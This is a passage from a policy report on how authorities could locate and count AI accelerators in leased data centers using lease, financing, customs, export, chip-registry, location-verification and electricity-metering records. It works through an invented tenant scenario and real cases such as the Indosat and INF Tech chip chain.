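Company VIII probably owns accelerators as well as holding leases. CoreWeave says substantially all of the subsidiary's assets secure the loan, and Bloomberg reports that the collateral includes GPUs. The same company therefore seems to both lease Building 3 and own the accelerators in it, though only since March 2026.

The tenant named in a data center lease and the owner of the hardware can be different companies. In August 2026, CoreWeave raised $2.6 billion through another company, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V-V, LLC, to buy and install equipment for particular customer contracts. The lenders have a claim on substantially all the assets of that company and its subsidiaries, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). If CoreWeave installed that equipment in Building 4, the lease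 would name CoreWeave, Inc., while the financing company or one of its subsidiaries would own the accelerators.

The Building 4 lease allows for such an arrangement. Applied Digital gave up any automatic claim on the tenant's equipment and agreed to sign a separate landlord's waiver. Lenders and leasing companies ask for these waivers so that they can repossess the equipment if the tenant stops paying. A waiver usually names the company it protects. In the invented example, Fenwick could have a waiver on file that names Larkspur as the owner of Bramble's accelerators, even though its lease mentions only Bramble.

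An authority could match CoreWeave's companies by asking each declaring party for its ultimate parent. That would not connect Larkspur with Bramble, because they belong to different groups. For them, the declaration would need separate fields for the tenant and the equipment owner.

The records also go out of date at different speeds. Kirkland & Ellis, CoreWeave's law firm, says in *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) that the August loan runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three. Under CoreWeave's earlier loans of this kind, the contracts lasted as long as the debt. When a contract ends, CoreWeave may renew it or rent the capacity to someone else, subject to criteria in the loan agreement. During a 15-year lease, the machines could have several users in turn without any change to the landlord's paperwork.

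### How much a lease proves

A lease is good evidence of where a tenant may put computers, who is first responsible for the space and how much power the tenant may draw, but not that the tenant has installed anything. CoreWeave's rent for each hall in Building 4 begins once the landlord has met the conditions for handing the hall over. The lease also provides for a letter from an outside firm confirming that the hall's infrastructure has passed its tests. The rent could begin and the firm could issue its letter while the hall was still empty.

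Equipment could also arrive before the lease's start date, because CoreWeave may get early access to a hall to begin its own work. An authority should therefore treat the start date as a reason to ask about equipment, not as the date it arrived.

Published contract values can help estimate a lease's power capacity when it isn't disclosed. They work out to about $1.9 million per megawatt per year for Lake Mariner and the first two Ellendale leases, and about $2.3 million for Abernathy. Three deals are too few for a reliable rule, and the services included may differ, but an authority could use such figures to notice a lease that was far too expensive for the power its landlord had declared.

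Code names are mostly a problem for outsiders. A permit or press release may use a project's code name, but a signed lease has to identify a legal entity, so an authority that can demand the lease can learn that entity's name. Similar company names are a bigger problem. The landlord of Building 4 is APLD ELN-02 C LLC, and the landlord of Building 2 is APLD ELN-02 LLC. Proximo's heading refers to Company VII, while CoreWeave's filing refers to Company VIII. Matching by name alone would produce errors even though nobody was hiding anything, so a declaration should include company registration numbers.

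**Shell tenants** are harder to identify. The tenant may be a new company with no staff or history, and a Delaware company's formation papers need not name its owners. Landlords rarely lease a large building to such a company without a guarantee, a deposit or proof of income. A guarantor's identity often shows who is behind the tenant, but a shell that can pay in advance may not need a guarantor.

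Rules on beneficial ownership, meaning the people who ultimately own or control a company, reduce this gap. The United Kingdom publishes the names of these owners, and American banks generally have to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company that opens an account. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the federal government, so a bank may know more than the authorities about who owns an American shell company.

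These rules would work well if Quillon had set up a shell company to rent Fenwick's hall. They would not reveal that Quillon is Bramble's customer, because Quillon owns no part of Bramble.

A lender is more likely to know about the customer, since the customer's payments cover the debt. It also has a growing reason to ask about export controls. Nichols, Kotlarsky and Blumberg (2026) report in the legal news service Law360 that enforcement actions involving data centers have started to emerge, particularly over export controls. But a lender cares mainly about repayment, and if the customer has good credit, the lender may not ask about that customer's own clients. If a company buys its accelerators with its own cash, there is no equipment lender to ask.

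Lease and financing records show little about retail colocation. A contract for a few racks may last only a year or two and give the customer a license rather than a lease, so it usually doesn't appear in the land registry. The sums are too small for a securities filing, and the customer may have bought its servers without a loan. Often the only record is the operator's customer file, which an authority would have to request from each operator and update as customers came and went.

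## What equipment sales, export and import records show

A lease rarely shows which machines the tenant installed. The companies that built, sold and shipped the machines know their type and number. Governments receive some of this information because accelerators often cross borders and American law controls their export. The companies' records are less useful for locating the machines, and most end before the machines reach a rented hall.

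### From the chip maker to the rented hall

Data centers seldom buy servers from Nvidia. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) explains that companies such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build the servers around Nvidia's chips and sell them to data center operators, directly or through intermediaries.

Suppose Larkspur buys Bramble's 5,000 accelerators through a distributor, in 625 imported servers. The table shows the records each step would normally leave.

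| Step | Record | Type and number | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker sells to server builder | Invoice, chip serial numbers | Yes | Builder's address |
| Builder sells to distributor | Invoice, server serial numbers | Yes | Distributor's address |
| Distributor sells to Larkspur | Invoice, delivery instructions | Yes | Fenwick's building, if the servers go straight there |
| Export | License, export filing | Usually | Consignee's address and country |
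| Transport | Bill of lading (sea) or air waybill | Packages and weight | Port or airport |
| Import | Customs entry | Partly | Port and importer's address |
| Delivery | Carrier's signed receipt | Packages | The building, or a warehouse |
| Installation | Warranty and support registration | Yes | The building, if the customer gives it |

**Invoices** show who paid, but not necessarily where the equipment is or who uses it. Until November 2025, Nvidia reported sales by country using customers' billing addresses. It then switched to the location of customers' headquarters, which added $7.9 billion to the 2024 billings attributed to China, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced*. Nvidia cautions that the end user and the shipping destination may be outside the country where the customer has its headquarters.

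The buyer named in a sales record can also be a front for another company. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, relays an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies.

Serial numbers are the best way to connect these records because they identify a machine regardless of who owns it. An inspector in Fenwick's hall could use the builder's list to check the labels on the 625 servers against the sale to Larkspur. Customs forms generally don't require serial numbers, but an attached invoice may list them.

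Mondaq explains that the exporter of record, or the company reexporting from a third country, must find out whether it needs an **export license** and apply for one. Recipients along the way must prevent diversion. An item's export control number is better than a tariff code for identifying advanced chips, because 3A090 and 4A090 cover those chips and the computers that contain them.

An American export filing also names the ultimate consignee, any intermediate consignee and the country of destination, and has a field for whether the ultimate consignee is a reseller. But American law keeps these filings confidential, and they exist only for goods that leave from the United States. A server built in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia may need an American license without producing one of these filings.

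**Warranty and support registrations** come closest to showing which data hall equipment is in, because a technician bringing a replacement part needs an address. Server makers usually tie the warranty to the serial number. A buyer that does its own repairs may never give an address, and if a buyer purchases through a distributor, the address on file may be the distributor's.

The chip maker can still learn a good deal about where the server builders' customers are. In November 2026, Nvidia told its server builders to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Jakarta Post's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026). Companies such as Dell told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. To enforce such a halt, Nvidia must be able to learn the destination country. It is harder to know what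 happens after delivery. In late 2024, Nvidia reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought.

### What a customs entry contains

A customs entry is the declaration an importer makes when goods arrive. The forms differ between countries, but most ask for:

- the importer, the foreign seller and the consignee, meaning the party entitled to receive the goods;
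- a tariff code, a description, the quantity, the weight and the value;
- the country of origin, the country of export and the port or airport of arrival;
- the number of the bill of lading or air waybill.

Almost every country uses the Harmonized System of tariff codes, whose first six digits mean the same thing everywhere. A server normally falls under 8471.50, processing units for computers. A circuit board that carries accelerators often falls under 8473.30, computer parts and accessories, and a bare processor under 8542.31. These codes do not depend on computing power or on what the processor is for, so a server with eight H100s can have the same code as an ordinary web server, and 8542.31 includes the controllers in cars and washing machines.

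A country may add its own digits to the customs code, so it could create a code for servers above a certain TPP. Without one, the declared price can help identify them. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $250,000 for eight. An analyst who divides value by quantity can easily pick out such servers among machines that cost a few thousand dollars each. This fails if one importer counts racks and another counts boxes, or if an importer understates the value.

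The description is even more useful when it includes a model number. Trade records cited by IBTimes UK show that Aivres, a Californian server builder, shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. No standard tariff code identifies Blackwell chips, so the investigators probably relied on descriptions or model numbers. An analyst can learn much less when the importer writes only "computer server".

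The consignee is often not the company that will use the machines. A distributor may import servers before it has found a buyer. A freight agent that combines several customers' goods in one shipment may appear as the consignee on the main transport document, while the buyer appears only on a second document that the agent issues. If a bank finances the purchase, the transport document may name the bank as consignee. A foreign buyer without a local office can hire a company to act as importer.

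Customs officers need to know what entered the country and who owes the duty. The port and the importer's address are enough for that, so officers have little reason to ask which data center hall the goods are going to. An authority that wanted to know could ask for the carrier's delivery receipt and compare it with the log at the operator's loading dock, but the receipt may give only the address of a warehouse where technicians assemble the racks.

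### Whose shipment records outsiders can buy

Several countries release records of individual shipments or let companies obtain them, and data vendors clean and sell the records. Vendors offer records from countries including India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Mexico and several in South America. The United States releases cargo lists for ships, though importers can ask it to withhold their names. It does not release cargo lists for aircraft, and expensive servers often travel by air.

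The EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and China generally publish trade data only as totals by product and trading partner. Those totals would show a sudden rise in server imports, but not who bought the servers. An outsider may still be able to trace a shipment from one of these places if it went to a country that publishes individual import records.

A government has its own customs records, but it would need the vendors or another government's help to learn what happened before the goods arrived. Both kinds of investigator also need other evidence. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which examined the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, combined shipment records with business registrations, visits to sites in four countries and more than 30 interviews.

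### How 2,304 chips reached Jakarta

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced one group of accelerators from the chip maker to the end customer. The steps below come from Tom's Hardware's summary, *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres.
2. Aivres sold 32 Nvidia GB200 racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, which makes 2,304.
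3. Aivres had already found Indosat a customer, INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. Indosat bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed a contract.
4. The racks were in place at Indosat's site in Jakarta by October 2025.

Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* dates the sale to Indosat to mid-2024, so more than a year passed before the hardware was installed. An authority that treated the sales record as proof of working hardware would have been wrong for most of that time.

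Accounts differ on whether the racks went to Jakarta or China. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* says they went to China, but Jakarta is much more likely. Indosat's customer wanted computing, which Indosat could supply over a network, and PC Gamer itself reports that lawyers considered the arrangement legal. Shipping the same racks to China without a license would have been illegal.

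The summaries attribute the details to unnamed people and to answers from the companies, and neither mentions a customs record. Customs data could have confirmed the sale from Aivres to Indosat and perhaps its value, but would not have identified INF Tech, which imported nothing. People who knew about the negotiations could identify INF Tech, and they also knew that representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads the AI institute, had taken part.

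Corporate records added information about Aivres' ownership. PC Gamer reports that Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist since 2023, owned a third of Aivres' parent. Asia Times quotes a Chinese financial columnist as saying that Aivres was listed in 2023 as a unit of Inspur's Shenzhen-listed company and later became its sister company. An authority would need to know who owned Aivres on the date of the sale, since a current company register could show different owners.

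This chain was easy to trace in one respect, because Indosat was the facility operator, equipment owner and equipment operator. It bought the racks, put them in its own site and rented out the computing. If the racks had been in a colocation building, an investigator who had identified the importer would still have had to find the facility operator.

The racks totaled about 83 million TPP (about 36,000 per chip), almost seven times the threshold in the November 2026 US rule. A supplier that knew about INF Tech would now need a license.

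### Registries that follow the chip

A chip registry would continue the record after import. The seller would enter each accelerator's serial number, and later owners would report each sale and move. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank CNAS, argues that exporters and American officials have no reliable way to know where chips go after export.

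Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips, while a hidden building may be hard to find and several small sites can work together as one. They propose first locating the chips, through declarations and inspections or by watching the factories, and then monitoring them continuously.

When accelerators are in a rented hall, different parties should declare who owns them and where they are. Larkspur would register its title to the 5,000 accelerators. Bramble would register Fenwick's address and the hall, because a finance company like Larkspur may not know when its customer moves a rack. Fenwick could confirm that Bramble rents the hall.

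Some owners would probably know little beyond the purchase. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that raised money to buy AI servers and lease them out. Its manager found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia. A family office director who invested $5 million could probably have told an authority who managed the fund, but not much about the data center.

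A registry also depends on people reporting moves that they may want to hide. Whoever runs it could check the entries through physical inspections or by querying the chips.

### What a location check can prove

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual design for verifying a chip's location, which relies on "landmark" servers whose positions are known. A landmark sends a message to the chip, the chip returns a reply that proves its identity, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most about 150 × *t* kilometers away.

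Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is within 600 kilometers, so it could be in Malaysia but cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip appear farther from the landmark. Slow connections have the same effect, so a late reply is a reason to investigate but does not prove that anyone moved the chip.

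The published error estimates are all much larger than a building:

- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives about 50 miles. The fund campaigns for the bill of that name.
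- FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, also by an advocate of the bill, gives a median error of about 60 miles but near-perfect identification of the country.

It is harder to identify the country a chip is in when it is near a border. Johor Bahru, where Epoch AI lists one of the world's largest AI data centers, is across a narrow strait from Singapore. A location check could show that Bramble's accelerators were in the right region, but not that they were in Fenwick's building or that Quillon was using them.

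Estimates of the cost of location verification are low. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by IAPS, a think tank that favors the method, estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates that fewer than 500 landmark servers could cover the world. Investigating chips that fail to respond would cost extra and could easily become the larger expense.

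A determined cheat would attack the proof of identity, which relies on a secret key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. A machine near the landmark could then pose as the missing chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose instead to identify each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method recognized GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

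The delay check also requires a running chip with a network connection. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the check gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The paper suggests using the check to find anomalies and then sending an inspector or asking for a video tour, though a video is easier to stage than a visit.

Nvidia already has a version of this technology. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described it as optional software that could indicate the country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. The tool is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Voltgrid News says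 no outsider has checked that figure. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement.

The equipment operator installs Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software on its servers, so the landlord is not involved. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software works on three generations of chips but offers cryptographic proof of identity only on the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 belongs to the oldest of the three, so it lacks this proof. A developer that runs its own accelerators in a colocation hall and does not rent them out would probably not count as a neocloud.

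Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. If both the landlord and the tenant grant access, inspectors could establish which hall the machines are in.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced chips that leave the United States. By early December 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include it in the final annual defense bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to vote on that bill, which it has passed every year for half a century.

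Drafts of the Chip Security Act would allow methods other than a device in every chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists regular audits or inventories at the approved destination, certification by an American-headquartered company that controls the chips, location checks by landmark server, and other mechanisms that the Commerce Department may choose. In a rented data center, an on-site inventory would record which accelerators were in which hall, while a location check would only narrow a chip's location to a 20-mile circle that might contain dozens of colocation buildings.

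The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It applied to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would not cover accelerators in an American colocation building. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and that a company with warning could move hardware before the auditors came. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, particularly for a tenant that can move its own machines in and out without telling the landlord.

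A 2025 amendment published by the House Rules Committee would also require license holders to report credible information that a chip was somewhere it should not be. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that companies, not the government, would keep the location data. It adds that the bill does not require a kill switch, so an authority that found a diverted chip could not use the mechanism to turn it off. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to verify a license before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

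The American chip industry's trade association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet the requirements. His account is secondhand, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. Two weeks later, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which is better evidence that at least a basic location check is feasible.

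A more serious objection is that extra requirements will push foreign customers toward Chinese chips, as a former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). If he is right, tracking American chips more closely would leave a larger share of the world's accelerators untracked.

### Accelerators outside the records

**Chips bought before a registry began** could be registered using the seller's old invoices, which would identify the first buyer. That buyer could be required to say where the chips are now or who bought them next. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply chain records with compulsory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers to find existing chips. Software updates may add location checks to some of these chips, but as Nvidia's tool shows, older generations may lack the strongest proof of identity.

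**Domestically made chips** may never cross a border, and those that don't have no export license or customs entry. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. An international registry could include these chips only if China supplied the records or let inspectors into the factories.

**Smuggled chips** may have accurate papers for the first part of their journey and false ones for the rest. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia plays down the problem by pointing to the much smaller number in court cases, but those cases cover only diversion that investigators found and prosecutors pursued.

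**Resale and movement after import** are the most common gap in these records. If Bramble moved 100 servers from Fenwick's hall to another landlord's building in the same country, no customs officer would see them. If Bramble sold them domestically, only the buyer and seller would have the invoice. Moving the servers abroad should create a new export record. Malaysia, for example, requires a permit for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country.

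Investigators sometimes find moved hardware by accident. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs through unprotected monitoring software on internet addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. They included 32 B300s, a recent Blackwell model whose export to China is tightly restricted. The software revealed each GPU's model and identifier, and a registry could have matched the identifier to the last declared owner. But Lava cautioned that traffic can pass through China while the machines are elsewhere, so someone would still have had to find the building.

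## What power contracts and meters show, and how they check the other records

Accelerators leave few trade records once they are inside a country, but they use electricity whenever they run. Someone meters and bills that electricity, so a record exists even if the tenant declares nothing. The record can show how much computing a hall could be doing, but it is much weaker evidence of how many machines are there or what they are doing.

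### Who buys the electricity

In most colocation buildings, the facility operator signs the contract with the electric utility and resells the power to its tenants. YTL Power, which runs a data center in Johor, includes power in its colocation service, according to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*. The utility then has one customer at the site and normally no record of the tenants.

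A tenant that rents a cold shell or a whole building may contract directly with the utility. The utility then knows the tenant's name, but not what hardware the tenant has installed. In November 2026, Malaysia announced a separate wholesale electricity market for large users, including data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. If operators buy power there, the market's records could show how much each company bought, but probably not which tenant used it.

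Some sites also generate their own power. A utility meter does not count electricity from on-site gas turbines, so an authority would also need to know how much they generate.

### Reserved, billed and metered power

A large site can have five different power figures in the same month. The last column is invented.

| Figure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | What the applicant hopes to use eventually | 150 MW |
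| Reserved | What the utility has agreed to supply | 100 MW |
| Billed | What the utility charges for as capacity | 80 MW |
| Metered peak | The highest average over a short interval | 50 MW |
| Average | Energy used in the month, divided by the hours | 40 MW |

The billed figure exceeds the metered peak because many US states set a minimum bill to protect utilities that have built lines for a customer who may never use them. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL 2025) puts these minimums at 60 to 85% of contracted demand. The example assumes 80%, so the site would pay the same capacity charge whether its peak was 30 megawatts or 79. An authority may learn little about use from the invoice, so it needs the meter readings.

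Malaysia plans to go further. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a data center that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 would still pay for the other 50 (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The aim is to stop companies from reserving electricity they may not need for another one to three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*.

This would make the reserved figure better evidence. If unused capacity is expensive, operators will reserve closer to what they expect to use, and a large gap between reserved and actual power will be harder to explain as caution. The operator would also have a commercial reason to ask a tenant why it was drawing so little, unless the tenant already had to pay for the whole reservation under its contract.

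Tom's Hardware suggests that the charge would also discourage companies from sending AI hardware to China while pretending to use it in Malaysia. It would probably be a weak deterrent. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price estimate, 3,400 H100s would cost more than $100 million. A smuggler selling them at a premium could pay for several megawatts of unused power, or run cheap servers to use it.

The metered peak also depends on the interval over which power is averaged. Florida's 2026 law on large electricity users defines the peak as the highest 15-minute average at a single location, according to Compute Law Blog, an anonymous site that cites the statute. A hall that drew 10 megawatts for five minutes and 4 megawatts for the next ten would register 6 megawatts for that interval.

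### What Texas asks large users to disclose

Texas has one of the most detailed disclosure laws for large electricity users. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) tells the state's utility commission to set standards for new or expanded connections where the total load at one site would exceed 75 megawatts. The commission may lower that threshold. The law covers the part of Texas served by ERCOT, the organization that runs most of the state's grid. The customer has to:

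- disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one;
- describe backup generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand;
- prove that it controls the site, through ownership, a lease or another legal interest;
- pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and make a financial commitment toward the new transmission lines.

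The law does not require the customer to name its tenants or describe its computers. The lease that proves site control would usually be for the land, so it would identify the developer's landlord, not the companies that will rent the halls.

The commission's draft rule of March 2026 would have required more from the customer, including a deed, a purchase or lease option, or a signed lease running at least five years from the date the site expects to receive power (Blumrosen, 2026, *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections*). The customer would also have supplied a schedule for each phase, its plans for site studies and permits, and $50,000 of security per megawatt requested. An authority could use the phase dates to decide when to ask about hardware.

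*Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission adopted a milder version of the rules on 18 September 2026. This version drops a nonrefundable fee and gives customers more time to meet their deadlines for taking power. Both changes make it cheaper to request more power than a project needs, although the law still requires a financial commitment.

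Exaggerated requests make this evidence much less reliable. In June 2026 ERCOT was tracking more than 438,000 megawatts of requests from large users, almost 89% of it for data centers, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026). By August the queue had reached 474,000 megawatts, and the governor ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audited the queue. The requests add up to several times the demand of the whole Texas grid, so developers cannot build most of these projects soon. An application is evidence of a plan, and requests that applicants disclose as similar should help officials avoid counting one plan twice.

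An approved site may have two capacity limits. Under the process Mondaq describes, ERCOT will give many new sites a firm limit, which they may always draw, and a higher one equal to the peak they asked for. To draw more than the firm limit, a site must agree to reduce its load when ERCOT tells it to, or pair with on-site generators. An authority estimating how many accelerators a site could run should use the higher limit, because the site may reach it for much of the year.

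The 75-megawatt threshold excludes many AI clusters. If cooling and other overheads add 40% to the IT load, a site just under the threshold could hold about 42,000 H100s. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026) says the draft covered a site that grew to 75 megawatts for the first time, but it covered a site already connected at that level only if the site added another 75 megawatts. Such a site could therefore have added 74 megawatts without a new disclosure.

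Confidentiality limits who can use the information. Only the commission and ERCOT may receive from a utility what a customer discloses about similar requests. The customer may leave out or anonymize competitively sensitive details. Customer-specific information that ERCOT collects to check compliance is exempt from the state's public records law. A federal agency or an international inspector would need separate legal authority to see it.

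The law also covers "co-location", which here means connecting a large user beside a power plant. Before a new large user shares a connection with certain existing plants, the plant's owner must notify ERCOT. The commission posts its decision on each notice online, without the confidential parts. An authority could use these notices to find sites where the utility's meter would miss some of the power.

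### Where operators meter tenants

The utility's meter is usually at the edge of the site, where it measures computers, cooling and lights together. Readings for individual tenants come from the facility operator's meters inside the building.

| Meter position | What it covers | Who normally holds the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The whole site | Utility and facility operator |
| Battery-backed supply | All computers in a building or hall | Facility operator |
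| Power distribution unit | A hall or a group of racks | Facility operator; sometimes tenant |
| Circuit to a cage or rack | One retail tenant | Facility operator |
| Rack power strip | Individual racks or sockets | Whoever owns the strip, often the tenant |
| Sensors in the server | One server or accelerator | Equipment operator |

Most retail operators can therefore read the power use of each tenant's circuits, and most wholesale landlords can read the power use of each hall. If tenants share a hall, the landlord can't tell from the hall reading how much power each one uses. If a tenant has its own hall, readings for parts of that hall may exist only in the tenant's systems.

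There are two exceptions. Some contracts charge a flat price for a circuit, and the operator can enforce the circuit's limit with a fuse, so an authority might have to require a meter. Other tenants run the building themselves, so no landlord has an independent reading, though the utility may have a meter for the building.

### From megawatts to accelerators

The number of accelerators a power supply can run is roughly the IT power divided by the power each accelerator needs, including its share of the server's power. Nvidia rates its DGX H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. Its newer, liquid-cooled GB200 NVL72 rack needs about 120 kilowatts.

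| System | Accelerators | Rated power | Power per accelerator | Accelerators per MW of IT load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 server | 8 | 10.2 kW | 1.28 kW | About 780 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | About 120 kW | About 1.67 kW | About 600 |

These figures leave out storage and network equipment elsewhere in the hall. They also use the maximum rated power, which machines may not reach. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured a server with eight H100s while it trained an image classifier and a language model. The server drew at most about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rating, even with the accelerators almost fully occupied. At that power draw, a megawatt could run about 950 H100s.

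If only the utility's reading is available, the analyst must first divide it by the power usage effectiveness (PUE) to remove cooling and other overheads. If a site draws 14 megawatts, a PUE of 1.4 means the computers use 10 megawatts, enough for about 7,800 H100s at their rated power. A PUE of 1.2 means they use 11.7 megawatts, enough for about 9,200. A wrong guess at the PUE could put the count off by about 1,300 accelerators, even before accounting for other equipment in the building.

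### How small 12 million TPP is

The 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 US rule is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives the same figure. That many H100s fill 95 DGX servers, which would draw about 1 megawatt at their rated power of 10.2 kilowatts each, or about 0.8 megawatts at the 8.4 kilowatts that Latif and colleagues measured.

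Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a cluster at the same threshold draws less power. At about 36,000 TPP per chip, four GB200 racks have 10.4 million TPP, and five have 13 million and draw about 600 kilowatts. If the threshold stays the same, clusters that just meet it will be harder to find in power records with each new generation of chips.

One megawatt is about 0.2% of the 473 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI gives for DayOne Nusajaya in Johor. Even a good utility meter can be wrong by about that much, and cooling on a hot afternoon could change the site's demand by far more, so nobody could detect the arrival of 95 servers from the site's total demand.

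The same servers are much easier to detect on a meter that covers less equipment. In a 10-megawatt hall, they would be a tenth of the load, and the operator would notice if they all started up in one week. In a retail building where most cages draw a few dozen kilowatts, a customer using a megawatt would stand out immediately. But the rule also counts linked data centers, so a customer covered by it could spread the megawatt among several buildings.

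Site readings would be useless for enforcing a limit as low as the 16 H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

### Why power gives a ceiling and not a count

The 8.7 megawatts drawn by Bramble's hall could power its 5,000 accelerators, almost 7,000 H100s, ordinary servers alone, or a mixture, such as 2,500 of Bramble's accelerators and 4.35 megawatts of ordinary servers. An authority that knew the accelerator type and had the landlord's cooling plans would still have to find out how much power went to other equipment.

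The ceiling also applies only to machines running at full power when the meter recorded its peak, so the hall could contain more. A machine still in its box draws no power, and an idle server draws only a fraction of its maximum. Software can also limit each accelerator's power, which slows it somewhat but lets more accelerators run on the same supply. A company could hide accelerators from a power check this way without changing any wiring.

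Tom's Hardware calls it "virtually impossible" to determine the number of accelerators from power use alone, because an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and both may draw less than their rating in real work. It concludes that reliable checks need physical inventories or a way to track each processor. This is right for an exact count, but an estimate that could be wrong by a third is still useful for deciding which of 50 halls to inspect first.

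### Telling training from other work

Power readings taken every second or faster show more than a bill does. When thousands of accelerators train one model, they calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the cluster's power can rise and fall within seconds. Power may drop further when the system saves a copy of the model. Machines that answer users' questions handle many separate requests at different moments, so their total power is smoother and tends to follow the time of day.

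Patel, Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft measured this difference in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024). In a production cluster that trained language models, power draw changed by more than a third of the cluster's capacity within two seconds. In a cluster that served language models to users, the largest change over the same interval was about a tenth. The researchers wanted to fit more servers onto the same power supply, so they did not test whether an outsider could identify an unknown workload from its power use.

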